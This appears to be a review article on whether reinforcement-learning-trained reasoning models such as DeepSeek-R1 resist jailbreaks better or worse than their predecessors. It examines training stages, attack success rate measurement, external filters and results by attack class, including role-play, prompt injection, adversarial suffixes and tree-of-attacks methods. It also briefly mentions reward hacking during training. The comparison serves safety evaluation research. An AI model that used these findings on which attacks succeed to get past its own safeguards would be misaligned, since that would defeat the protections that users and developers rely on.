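# Jailbreak robustness of reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, compared with their predecessors

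## What is being compared, and why personas come into it

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes a long passage of working, its chain of thought, before it answers. The best-known early examples are OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. OpenAI and DeepSeek trained these models with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. DeepSeek mostly rewarded correct answers to problems in mathematics, coding, science and logic.

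Earlier chat models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, answer without long reasoning and have learned to refuse some requests, including requests for help making weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model produce content it was trained to refuse. Rewarding correct mathematics does not directly train refusals, so it could leave them unchanged or weaken them. It could also strengthen them if the model uses its reasoning to spot a trick. Studies from 2024 to 2026 have reported both weaker and stronger resistance, partly because they make different comparisons.

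### From base model to reasoning model

Each of these models starts as a base model, a network that has learned in pretraining to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. DeepSeek-V3-Base learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. A base model continues whatever text it receives. After a question, it may write an answer or more questions, because web pages contain both.

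Developers usually turn a base model into a chat model in two steps, an approach that *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes as conventional. The first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to imitate example responses token by token. In the second, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own responses and a reward model scores them. The reward model is another network, trained on people's judgments of which responses they prefer. The chat model can learn to refuse at either step, from examples that contain refusals or from a reward model that gives harmful responses low scores.

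Outcome-based reinforcement learning, also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), uses a checker in place of the reward model. The checker may be a rule that compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or a program that runs code against tests. A correct result earns the reward whatever reasoning led to it.

DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization, samples 16 responses to each question and compares their rewards. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so a group whose responses all earn the same reward provides no training signal. The algorithm also penalizes the model for diverging from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek kept that penalty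 small and replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps, which lets the model change substantially over thousands of steps.

### DeepSeek's family tree

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls R1 the clearest documentation of how to train a reasoning model. DeepSeek built V3, R1-Zero and R1 from the same base model, by these stages:

| Stage | Starting point | Supervised examples | Rewards |
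|---|---|---|---|
| V3, fine-tuning | V3-Base | 1.5 million | none |
| V3, reinforcement learning | fine-tuned V3 | none | correctness; preference |
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | none | correctness; format |
| R1, stage 1 | V3-Base | thousands, with reasoning | none |
| R1, stage 2 | stage 1 model | none | correctness; consistent language |
| R1, stage 3 | V3-Base again | about 800,000 | none |
| R1, stage 4 | stage 3 model | none | correctness; consistent language; helpfulness and safety in the last 400 of 1,700 steps |

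R1-Zero is the purest case of outcome-based reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning and rewarded V3-Base only for answering correctly and putting its reasoning between the right tags. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. None of the rewards depended on courtesy, honesty or refusal. But DeepSeek did put every problem in a short template that described a conversation between a User and an Assistant who thinks before answering.

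R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 through a longer process. For stage 1, it collected R1-Zero's correct solutions and had people, then a language model, rewrite some of them in a conversational style, which was a deliberate product decision. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek warns that such vivid reasoning reflects DeepSeek's own engineering and may lead users to trust the model more than they should. At least part of R1's style therefore came from supervised examples.

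In stage 3, DeepSeek sampled about 600,000 correct reasoning examples from the stage 2 model and added about 200,000 others on writing, factual questions, translation and the model's knowledge of itself. It then fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set instead of continuing from the stage 2 model, as an outside analysis, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), also notes. The released R1 therefore never went through the reinforcement learning of stage 2. It learned to imitate a model that had, which is distillation, and then went through 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning itself.

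DeepSeek added the preference and safety rewards in the last 400 of those steps. It trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and applied it to R1's whole output, including the reasoning. The helpfulness reward was based only on the final answer. DeepSeek kept this phase short because longer training against a preference model led to reward hacking, in which the score rises while real performance falls. R1's training therefore combined imitation, correctness rewards and brief safety training, and each could contribute to its resistance to jailbreaks.

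V3 is not a clean control either, because it also went through reinforcement learning and because it and R1 contributed to each other's training. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3's reinforcement learning included rule-based rewards for correct mathematics and code. Its supervised reasoning examples were derived from an internal R1 model, through specialist models that combined R1's accuracy with a more concise style. R1's training reused part of V3's fine-tuning data, and V3 helped refine R1's first training examples and judge its answers.

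### Three meanings of "predecessor"

A claim that a reasoning model is weaker or stronger than its predecessor can refer to any of three models.

The predecessor may be the base model. R1-Zero and V3-Base come close to a matched pair, meaning two models that differ, as far as is known, only in the training step under study. But V3-Base had no refusal training, apart from whatever it picked up from the many answers by OpenAI's models that DeepSeek found in its web data. It therefore has few refusals for a jailbreak to overcome, so this pair cannot show how correctness rewards affect existing refusals.

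More often the predecessor is the sibling chat model, as when a study compares R1 with V3. Both have had training beyond the base model, and a user might well choose between them. But they differ in their supervised examples, the amount of reinforcement learning, their safety training and whether they think before answering, so a gap in robustness between them has at least four possible explanations.

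For OpenAI's o1, the predecessor is the company's previous product, GPT-4o. OpenAI (2024) reports in the o1 system card that it pretrained the model on a mixture of public, licensed and in-house data, then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. In the card's section on data and training, OpenAI does not name a base model, give the sequence of training stages or say that o1 descends from GPT-4o, the model it tests o1 against. No lineage as full as DeepSeek's is public for the two models, so outsiders cannot tell whether they share a base. OpenAI also trained o1 to reason about the company's safety policies, so comparing o1 with GPT-4o means comparing whole products.

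Small-scale studies also often compare distilled versions of R1 with the Qwen and Llama models they were made from. DeepSeek produced the distilled versions by fine-tuning several of those models on the 800,000 examples from stage 3. It applied no reinforcement learning to them, so a change in their refusals is evidence about imitation.

### Measuring jailbreaks

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a judge finds that the model gave the forbidden content. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or a judge model, which is a language model that reads the request and the response and gives a verdict.

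Two benchmarks recur throughout this literature. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, assembled 510 harmful behaviours and tested 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences, with a fixed response length and a trained classifier as judge. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wrote or gathered 313 forbidden prompts and a scoring rule that gives credit only for useful answers. The rule is

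score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and a judge model's two quality ratings run from 0 to 1 after rescaling. A model that agrees to help and then rambles scores close to zero. The rule has a side effect for the comparisons in this report. A reasoning model that is no more willing than its sibling, but more able, can still score as more dangerous, because its answers are more specific. DeepSeek itself warns that R1's reasoning can make a dangerous plan more workable.

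Success rates from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on how success is measured. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack that translates requests into little-used languages. Its success rate was 96.0% when measured by searching for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when measured by a judge model following StrongREJECT's criteria. In many of the apparent successes, the model only translated the request back into English.

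The number of attempts matters as much, because many studies count a request as broken if any of K attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so an attack that works on 1% of attempts has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts.

The choice of judge can reverse which model looks weaker. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight judges on the same responses from Llama-2 and Llama-3 under one attack. HarmBench's classifier gave a higher attack success rate for Llama-2 (4.4%) than for Llama-3 (1.9%), though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI's moderation tool gave a higher rate for Llama-3 (7.7%, against 3.5% for Llama-2). A human annotator found almost no difference. A gap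 of a few percentage points between a reasoning model and its predecessor, measured with a single judge, is therefore weak evidence that one is more robust than the other.

A test of DeepSeek's official service measures the model together with an external filter, a separate system that blocks or withdraws the model's responses. DeepSeek calls this filter its risk control system. It checks each user's message against a list of keywords, sends any match, with the response, to V3 for review against written safety standards, and can then retract the exchange. Anyone who downloads R1's weights runs the model without this filter, so DeepSeek advises developers to add their own.

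### The persona question

The training history also matters because it may shape the character a chat model plays. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) starts from the observation that predicting text well requires modelling the people who write it and the characters they write about. For example, a base model that continues a story about two rival colleagues has to keep track of what each of them wants. On this account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, each a character with its own manner, values and aims. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, but context can still bring out the others.

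Many jailbreaks ask the model to play another character. If a successful attack works by eliciting a persona that does not share the Assistant's scruples, the attack success rate might indicate how many such personas prompting can still elicit. That would make it a rough measure of the model's persona range, the set of personas that prompting can make it adopt and sustain. This inference is doubtful for at least some attacks. Marks and colleagues think that strings of optimized gibberish exploit flaws in the network, so the model is still playing the Assistant but doing it badly.

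Two predictions follow about what reinforcement learning on correct answers does to that range.

One possibility is that reinforcement learning consolidates a single character. Marks and colleagues treat each training episode as evidence about what sort of character would respond that way. R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million responses during training, all in the Assistant's turn of a dialogue and all pushed towards the same careful problem-solving. If evidence accumulates as they suggest, the model becomes more likely to play one character and harder to prompt into playing another. Role-play attacks should then succeed less often against reasoning models. These models should also show lower persona fidelity, slipping out of even harmless characters that a user asks them to play.

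The rival prediction is that reinforcement learning weakens the trained assistant persona. When the reward depends only on correctness, a kindly tutor and a cynical mercenary who reach the same answer receive the same reward. Thousands of training steps that never reward a refusal could erode the character established by earlier fine-tuning or, in a model like R1-Zero, fail to establish it firmly in the first place. Attack success rates should then rise, and the model should be easy to prompt into a wider range of characters.

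Both predictions assume that personas are the right unit, which is disputable. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models that picked up arbitrary quirks, such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger, from stories about human characters. These quirks are unlikely to belong to any coherent persona from pretraining. In a shorter statement of its persona selection model, Anthropic also raises the possibility that longer and more intensive training after pretraining will make AI systems less persona-like. Marks and colleagues had no sense that this happened during 2025, when such training grew substantially, but they consider it plausible for the future. If it does happen, a change in the attack success rate might have little to do with which characters a model can play.

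## DeepSeek's own comparison of R1 with V3

The safety appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* contains the best-documented comparison of R1 with V3. DeepSeek put the same questions to both models, with and without jailbreaks, and ran each test with and without its external filter. Without the filter, V3 gave unsafe responses to 36.4% of the jailbreak prompts and R1 to 85.9%.

A developer has little reason to exaggerate a result like that. The paper also went through peer review, and Nature published it in September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, with the same safety tables in its supplement. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek added clarifications about the model's safety in response to the reviewers' comments.

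### Questions, templates and labels

DeepSeek sorted unsafe topics into four categories (discrimination, illegal and criminal behaviour, harmful behaviour, and ethical issues) and 28 subcategories. It wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each subcategory and translated them into English, making 1,120 questions in total. For the jailbreak test, it assembled 2,232 templates (ready-made jailbreak texts) and combined them at random with the questions.

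A version of GPT-4o from November 2024 acted as judge and gave each response one of three labels:

- Unsafe: the response fails to meet ethical and safety standards.
- Safe: the response addresses the question, acknowledges the risk and cautions the user.
- Rejected: the model simply declines, or the filter blocks the exchange.

DeepSeek prefers safe responses to rejections because users learn nothing about the risk from a bare refusal. The unsafe rate corresponds to the attack success rate in other studies, but it is looser than the StrongREJECT score because a response can break the standards without helping an attacker much.

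DeepSeek compared a sample of the judge's labels with human assessments and found more than 95% agreement. For the jailbreak test, it rewrote the judge's instructions to focus on manipulation. Some of the rise in unsafe responses under jailbreaks could therefore come from a stricter judge, but DeepSeek used the new instructions for both V3 and R1.

The table gives the results in percent. DeepSeek published the unsafe and rejected shares, and the safe share is the remainder. The first two rows and the two OpenAI rows matter most here. DeepSeek also tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B.

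| Model | Direct: unsafe | Direct: rejected | Direct: safe | Jailbreak: unsafe | Jailbreak: rejected | Jailbreak: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 17.6 | 8.1 | 74.3 | 36.4 | 8.9 | 54.7 |
| R1 | 25.2 | 5.6 | 69.2 | 85.9 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| V3 with filter | 5.3 | 25.4 | 69.3 | 2.3 | 46.5 | 51.2 |
| R1 with filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 64.2 | 4.3 | 87.3 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 17.1 | 60.9 | 30.4 | 57.3 | 12.3 |
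| o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 40.6 | 12.1 | 79.8 | 8.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 85.7 | 26.2 | 21.9 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8 | 5.4 | 80.8 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 45.1 |

### Direct questions

On direct questions, R1's unsafe rate is 7.6 percentage points higher than V3's. The rates correspond to 282 unsafe responses from R1 and 197 from V3. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even if each Chinese question and its English translation count as one item.

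The difference depends heavily on the topic. R1 gave 51 more unsafe responses than V3 about illegal and criminal behaviour (28.9% against 17.3%) and 30 more about harmful behaviour (32.5% against 17.5%). It gave 6 more on ethical issues and 2 fewer on discrimination. One possible reason, which these results do not test, is that answering questions about crime more often involves explaining a method, and DeepSeek had trained R1 intensively to work out methods.

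DeepSeek's commentary describes R1 as performing exceptionally well on illegal and criminal behaviour. This fits only the filtered service, where R1's unsafe rate in the category is 6.6%. Without the filter, the rate is 28.9%, the highest of any model in the comparison.

### Jailbreaks

Under jailbreaks, the gap between the two models grows from 7.6 points to 49.5. V3's safe share falls from 74.3% to 54.7%, and R1's from 69.2% to 12.2%. Wan and colleagues found that judges often disagree by a few points, which is too little to account for this gap. An outside test in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* also found some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3.

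Without the filter, R1 rejected 5.6% of direct questions but only 1.9% of jailbreak prompts. DeepSeek writes that every model rejected more under attack, but its own table shows this exception. When asked dangerous questions directly, R1 mostly answered with warnings instead of refusing. Under the jailbreak templates, most of those careful answers became unsafe ones.

Under jailbreaks, 12.3% of GPT-4o's responses are safe, almost the same share as R1's, but most of its other responses are rejections, whereas most of R1's are unsafe. A low safe share can therefore mean that a model often complies or that it often refuses, and only the unsafe rate distinguishes the two cases.

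DeepSeek's other results give little support to the idea that R1 is weaker against jailbreaks because it follows instructions more faithfully, including those in a jailbreak. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions, R1 scored 83.3 and V3 scored 86.1. However, IF-Eval uses ordinary requests, so R1 could still be more compliant with the kinds of instructions found in jailbreaks.

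The 49.5-point gap would also matter less to a persistent attacker. If every template had an independent 36.4% chance of working on V3, an attacker would have about an 84% chance of at least one success in four attempts and 90% in five, roughly the same as in one attempt on R1. Real attempts are not independent, because many templates fail on the same questions, so an attacker would probably need more attempts on V3 than this.

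DeepSeek did not test the models against an attacker who adapts. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post on a Springer Nature community site, calls the safety evaluation very thorough but objects that all of it is static, whereas malicious users look for new ways to get past safeguards. A fixed set of templates suits a comparison of two models, since both face the same attacks, but it is less suited to estimating how often a determined person would succeed against either.

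DeepSeek also reports a single figure, 85.9%, for all 2,232 templates, without separating role-play from other techniques. The figure therefore does not show whether R1 complied because it adopted another persona or for some other reason.

### What the filter changes

When a keyword in a user's message triggers DeepSeek's filter, V3 reviews the exchange against eleven safety standards. V3 writes an analysis and lists any standards the response violates. The first standard requires V3 to watch for jailbreaks, including role-play and leading questions. Others cover local law, insults, advice on crime, invented private data and risky financial advice.

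DeepSeek's filter lowers V3's unsafe rate under jailbreaks from 36.4% to 2.3% and R1's from 85.9% to 4.3%, which shrinks the gap between the models from 49.5 percentage points to 2. R1's rejection rate rises from 1.9% to 87.3%. Someone who tested only DeepSeek's official service, which uses the filter, could conclude that R1 is very hard to jailbreak, although without the filter the jailbreaks produced unsafe text in most cases.

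The filter cut unsafe responses by about 95% under jailbreaks but by only about two thirds on direct questions. DeepSeek does not explain the difference, but jailbreak templates add a lot of text to a message, which may make a keyword match more likely. On direct questions, the filter also lowered both models' share of safe responses by 5 percentage points, so it replaced some acceptable answers with rejections.

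More than a third of V3's responses to jailbreak prompts are unsafe, but when it reviews finished exchanges against written standards, it catches most of the unsafe ones. A model can evidently recognize a bad response more reliably than it avoids writing one, at least when it is directly prompted to check.

The filter also complicates comparison with OpenAI's models. DeepSeek tested other companies' models with whatever filters those companies run, so the figures for o1 and GPT-4o cover each model and any filter together. Under jailbreaks, o1 gave unsafe responses to 12.1% of the prompts and rejected 79.8%, while GPT-4o gave unsafe responses to 30.4% and rejected 57.3%. The reasoning model, o1, had the lower unsafe rate of the two, whereas R1 had a higher rate than V3 when both were tested without DeepSeek's filter.

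That reversal could come from o1 itself or from a filter around it. DeepSeek presumes that strict filtering explains why o1 rejected half of the direct questions, but it had no unfiltered version to check. With its own filter, R1 had results much like o1's, with few unsafe responses, very many rejections and a safe share of about 8%, so a robust model and a weak model behind a strict filter can get nearly the same results.

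For the same reason, DeepSeek's description of R1's safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's needs qualifying. The two models are fairly close on direct questions, where 25.2% of R1's responses and 22.0% of GPT-4o's were unsafe. Under jailbreaks, R1's unsafe rate is 55.5 points higher, though an unknown part of that gap may be due to OpenAI's filters.

### Counting the chain of thought

DeepSeek also compared the models on six public benchmarks. It took the scores for four of them from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, and ran the other two itself. On five of the six, V3 and R1 are within about 2 points of each other, with scores of roughly 95 to 98 out of 100, where higher is safer.

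Such high scores leave little room for a difference between the models. One of these five benchmarks, SimpleSafetyTests, contains requests that almost anyone would consider harmful, and *HELM Safety* (Stanford CRFM, 2024) describes it as a rough lower bound. R1 scored slightly higher on it than V3, 97.5 against 95.3.

HarmBench, which DeepSeek ran itself, is the exception. DeepSeek scored R1 once with its chain of thought hidden and once with it shown:

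| HarmBench safety score | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 67.0 | 96.0 |
| R1, reasoning hidden | 58.0 | 96.3 |
| R1, reasoning shown | 35.0 | 89.3 |

Without the filter, R1 trails V3 by 9 points if only its final answers count and by 32 points if its reasoning counts too. Most of the 32-point gap therefore comes from cases where R1's final answer was acceptable but its reasoning was not. V3 writes no separate reasoning, so it has less text where it could make a mistake.

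Which score is more relevant depends on whether users can see the reasoning. Anyone who runs R1 from its downloaded weights can read the chain of thought, and harmful instructions are as usable there as in the answer. For a service that shows only answers, the 9-point gap is more relevant. DeepSeek tried to make the reasoning safe too by applying R1's safety reward to the whole output, but on this benchmark the reasoning was still much less safe than the answers.

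Even the 9-point gap between V3's answers and R1's is uncertain, because HarmBench scores depend on how the test is run. DeepSeek found a judge based on Llama-2-13B, a relatively small model, unreliable and replaced it with GPT-4o. HELM uses its own classifier and gives the model the harmful requests directly, whereas Mazeika and colleagues wrapped them in attacks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists HELM's HarmBench score for R1 as 0.47, or 47 out of 100. HELM's other four scores for that entry match DeepSeek's figures for R1 with its reasoning shown, but DeepSeek's HarmBench score for that version was 35. The two tests differ by 12 points on what appears to be the same model, which is more than the gap between V3 and R1.

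DeepSeek attributes R1's poor HarmBench result partly to copyright. The benchmark includes requests for protected text, and R1 did not refuse when asked for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". Reproducing a song is a different kind of failure from explaining how to build a weapon, so the score of 35.0 overstates the physical danger. DeepSeek gives no separate score for copyright, so the size of the overstatement is unclear. Lyrics might also explain part of the score difference between hidden and shown reasoning, if R1 sometimes included them in its reasoning but not in its answer.

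The jailbreak table has only one unfiltered row for R1, and DeepSeek does not specify whether the judge read the chain of thought. In the benchmark table, the plain label "DeepSeek R1" means that the reasoning is shown. If the jailbreak table uses the label the same way, some of the responses counted in R1's 85.9% had unsafe reasoning but an acceptable answer. The gap between the two models' final answers would then be smaller than 49.5 points.

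### Fifty other languages

DeepSeek also translated its direct questions into 50 more languages, which gave 9,330 questions. It awarded 5 points for a safe response, 4 for a rejection and none for an unsafe one, and reported the total as a percentage of the maximum. Without the filter, V3 scored 75.3% and R1 74.2%, close to GPT-4o's 75.2%. With the filter, V3 scored 86.5% and R1 85.9%.

The same formula gives V3 80.8% and R1 73.7% on the original Chinese and English questions. In the other languages, V3's score falls by more than 5 points while R1's barely changes, which explains the near tie. This suggests that V3's advantage was partly specific to the two languages that dominate its training data, although the question sets differ because DeepSeek translated only a sample for less common languages.

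*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that R1 and V3 tie overall on the multilingual test, but their scores differ by language. V3 does better in 28 languages, R1 does better in 20, and they score the same in two. V3 leads by 8.6 points in Korean and 7.3 in Vietnamese. R1 leads by 16.9 points in Somali, V3's weakest language, and by 8.3 in Tibetan. DeepSeek observes that R1 may reason in English when a user writes in another language. This could help R1 apply what it learned about safety in English, but DeepSeek did not test whether it does. The multilingual test contained no jailbreaks, so it does not weaken the finding that R1 is much easier to jailbreak than V3.

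### The models missing from the tables

These tests compare R1 with V3, two finished products that differ in much more than reinforcement learning, so the results cannot isolate its effect. None of the tests includes V3-Base or R1-Zero.

DeepSeek could have run a more informative test with R1-Zero and the intermediate models from stages 1, 2 and 3 of R1's training, whose scores in mathematics, coding and instruction following it reports in the same paper. Running the jailbreak test on the stage 1 and stage 2 models would have come close to measuring the effect of rewards for correct answers alone. Comparing the stage 3 model with the released R1 would have shown whether the final round of reinforcement learning, with its 400 steps of helpfulness and safety rewards, made the model harder or easier to jailbreak.

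## Independent tests of open-weight models, and why they disagree

In DeepSeek's own tests, jailbreaks produced unsafe responses from R1 more than twice as often as from V3. At least four outside studies have compared the two models, with less consistent results. R1 usually gave more harmful responses than V3 to plain requests. Under jailbreaks, which model was more robust depended on the attack, and R1 was somewhat more robust than V3 on two of three collections of jailbreak prompts.

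### Harmful requests, plain and disguised

Three of the studies gave both models harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks.

The test in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* used 200 requests from HarmBench and judged the responses with Llama-Guard, a classifier that flags unsafe text. The researchers produced the jailbreaks by showing R1 four published examples and having it write new ones.

In *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,100 test cases in Chinese and English, based on a Chinese safety standard for generative AI. The topics range from subversion and discrimination to trade secrets and privacy. GPT-4o and a Qwen model judged the responses, and people checked a sample. The jailbreak version has 1,000 prompts, which language models drafted and safety experts refined. People reviewed all of R1's and V3's responses to the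 jailbreak prompts.

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used existing benchmarks, with GPT-4o as judge. The largest, AIR-Bench, has 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies. The paper's jailbreak test used 810 prompts from the WildGuard dataset.

The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses. Ying and colleagues' figures for direct requests are averages over four categories.

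| Test | Study | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: HarmBench | *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* | 18.0 | 30.0 |
| Direct: Chinese standard, in Chinese | Ying and colleagues | 9.3 | 22.5 |
| Direct: Chinese standard, in English | Ying and colleagues | 12.9 | 62.2 |
| Direct: AIR-Bench | Zhou and colleagues | 61.2 | 48.4 |
| Direct: help with cyberattacks | Zhou and colleagues | 85.4 | 92.6 |
| Direct: misuse of a code interpreter | Zhou and colleagues | 17.8 | 50.4 |
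| Jailbreak: HarmBench | *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* | 66.0 | 72.5 |
| Jailbreak: WildGuard | Zhou and colleagues | 84.6 | 73.9 |
| Jailbreak: Chinese standard | Ying and colleagues | mostly 95–100 | mostly 80–95 |

On the direct HarmBench requests, the percentages correspond to 60 harmful responses from R1 and 36 from V3. Half of the difference comes from requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, where R1 gave harmful responses to 13 of 28 requests and V3 to one. The two models tied on harassment and differed by only three responses on cybercrime and three on misinformation. DeepSeek also found the widest gap on crime, so R1's skill at working out methods may partly explain the difference. But cybercrime requests also call for methods, and V3 was nearly as unsafe as R1 on those.

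Ying and colleagues say in their introduction that R1's average attack success rate is 30.4% higher than V3's. They must mean percentage points, because the category rates across both languages average 11.1% for V3 and 42.3% for R1, which is nearly four times as high. The difference is 31.25 points, as the body of the paper reports. The gap is 49 points in English and 13 in Chinese.

Ying and colleagues attribute the overall gap to R1's visible chain of thought, but they did not score its answers separately from its reasoning. The visible reasoning also does not explain why the gap is so much smaller in Chinese. R1 may have learned to refuse these topics mainly in Chinese. Ying and colleagues do not say whether they ran the downloaded weights or used DeepSeek's service, so a keyword filter like DeepSeek's could also have narrowed the gap in Chinese.

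AIR-Bench is the exception among the direct tests, with R1 safer than V3 by 12.8 points. Zhou and colleagues also gave both models 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. R1 fully answered 96.0% of them, against 98.0% for V3, so its better AIR-Bench result did not come from refusing indiscriminately. But R1 did worse than V3 on both cybersecurity tests. The paper's main finding is that R1 is much less safe than OpenAI's o3-mini, which is not a predecessor of R1.

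The AIR-Bench result is hard to reconcile with the English result from Ying and colleagues, because both studies used GPT-4o as a judge. They differed in how strictly they scored responses and in the topics they covered, but neither study shows which difference matters more. Zhou and colleagues counted a response as safe only if it contained nothing that would help with the malicious request, and V3 failed that standard most of the time.

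Zhou and colleagues also compared Llama 3.3 70B with the version that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's outputs. The distilled model was less safe on all four direct tests, by 4 to 27 points. But jailbreak attacks succeeded on 74.6% of prompts against the distilled model and 82.1% against the original Llama, which contradicts their conclusion that distillation made the model less safe in every test.

### When jailbreaks reverse the order

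The jailbreak results conflict partly because the attacks differed in strength. DeepSeek's templates drew unsafe responses from V3 only 36.4% of the time, so the rate for R1 could be much higher. In most categories, Ying and colleagues' attacks succeeded against V3 at least 95% of the time, which left little room for a higher rate against R1.

A ceiling of this kind can hide a gap between models but cannot reverse it. On WildGuard, R1's attack success rate was 10.6 points lower than V3's, a difference too large to be chance with 810 prompts. Zhou and colleagues saw cases in which R1 identified the danger in its chain of thought and then gave a relatively safe answer, and others in which it identified the danger but complied anyway. Elsewhere, the paper gives R1 a WildGuard safety rate of 33.2%, which would imply an attack success rate of 66.8% instead of 73.9%, but V3's rate is higher than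 both.

The jailbreak result in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* points in the opposite direction, but the evidence is weak, since the gap of 6.5 points amounts to 13 requests out of 200 and could easily be chance. The same attacks raised the share of harmful responses from 0.5% to 73.0% for Google's Gemma-2-9B and from 13.5% to 76.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. Four models that differed widely on direct requests all ended up between 66% and 76%, so a model's readiness to refuse a plain request was a poor predictor of how it would respond to these jailbreaks.

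In tests by Ying and colleagues, the reasoning model R1 did better under jailbreaks than the chat model V3. They nevertheless write that reasoning models do worse than chat models even under jailbreaks, which holds for some of the other models they tested.

### Thirty-five security probes

Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, reported the most favourable overall result for reasoning models. They used garak, a security testing toolkit, to compare three pairs of models on 35 probes, each a set of prompts for one kind of attack. They sampled each probe three times per model and counted an attempt as a success only if the model complied fully.

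The reasoning models had an average attack success rate of 42.51%, compared with 45.53% for the non-reasoning models. The rate was 34.94% for R1 and 39.14% for V3. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron, a reasoning model, had a rate of 53.50%, compared with 58.64% for Meta's Llama 3.3. The two Qwen models had nearly equal rates, with 39.08% for the reasoning model QwQ-32B and 38.83% for Qwen2.5-Coder.

These averages conceal large differences between classes of attack:

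| Class of attack (number of probes) | V3 | R1 | Llama 3.3 | Nemotron | Qwen Coder | QwQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play (17) | 26.0 | 26.2 | 59.6 | 65.9 | 26.1 | 31.3 |
| Prompt injection (6) | 52.0 | 52.6 | 82.0 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 54.1 |
| Malware requests (4) | 89.5 | 64.2 | 75.1 | 70.6 | 88.6 | 61.7 |
| Cross-site scripting (4) | 37.2 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 1.1 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| Terminal control codes (2) | 59.2 | 55.2 | 33.7 | 42.3 | 55.4 | 62.1 |
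| Adversarial suffix (1) | 0.0 | 47.4 | 23.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.3 |
| Tree of attacks (1) | 3.7 | 81.5 | 48.1 | 25.9 | 40.7 | 81.5 |

Prompt injection is an attempt to override a model's instructions. Cross-site scripting prompts are meant to make the model write code that could steal data through a web page. Control codes could hijack a user's terminal. An adversarial suffix is a string added to the end of a request. A tree of attacks is an automated method that generates jailbreaks in several steps and discards the weaker ones.

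Averaged over the three pairs, reasoning models did much worse on the tree of attacks (63.0% against 30.8%) and on the suffix (29.9% against 7.7%). They did much better on cross-site scripting (4.4% against 33.1%) and malware requests (65.5% against 84.4%).

R1's better average depends on the mix of probes. Almost half of them are role-play prompts, on which R1 and V3 tied, and the two attacks that hurt R1 most have one probe each. If every class counted equally, R1 would have the worse average, at 46.7% to V3's 38.2%. The result for the tree of attacks also comes from little data. All six rates are multiples of 1/27, so they probably come from 27 attempts per model, with 22 successes against R1 and one against V3. The gap is far too wide to be chance, but it may reflect only a handful of distinct prompts.

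Role-play prompts are the most relevant test of whether reasoning training weakens the assistant persona, because they ask the model to become a character without rules. DeepSeek's pair shows no difference. In the other two pairs, the reasoning models complied 5 to 6 points more often, as would be expected if the persona were weaker, but the effect is small.

The models are too loosely paired to assign even that effect to reasoning training:

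- R1 and V3 share a base model but differ in most of their later training.
- Qwen2.5-Coder specializes in programming and QwQ does not, which could affect the malware and scripting results in particular.
- Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters and Nemotron has 49 billion, and a different company carried out Nemotron's later training. Galinkin works at that company, Nvidia.

Nemotron resisted the suffix and tree-of-attacks jailbreaks better than Llama 3.3, while R1 and QwQ did far worse than their non-reasoning counterparts. Training a model to reason therefore does not inevitably make it more vulnerable to these two attacks.

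### Comparisons across companies

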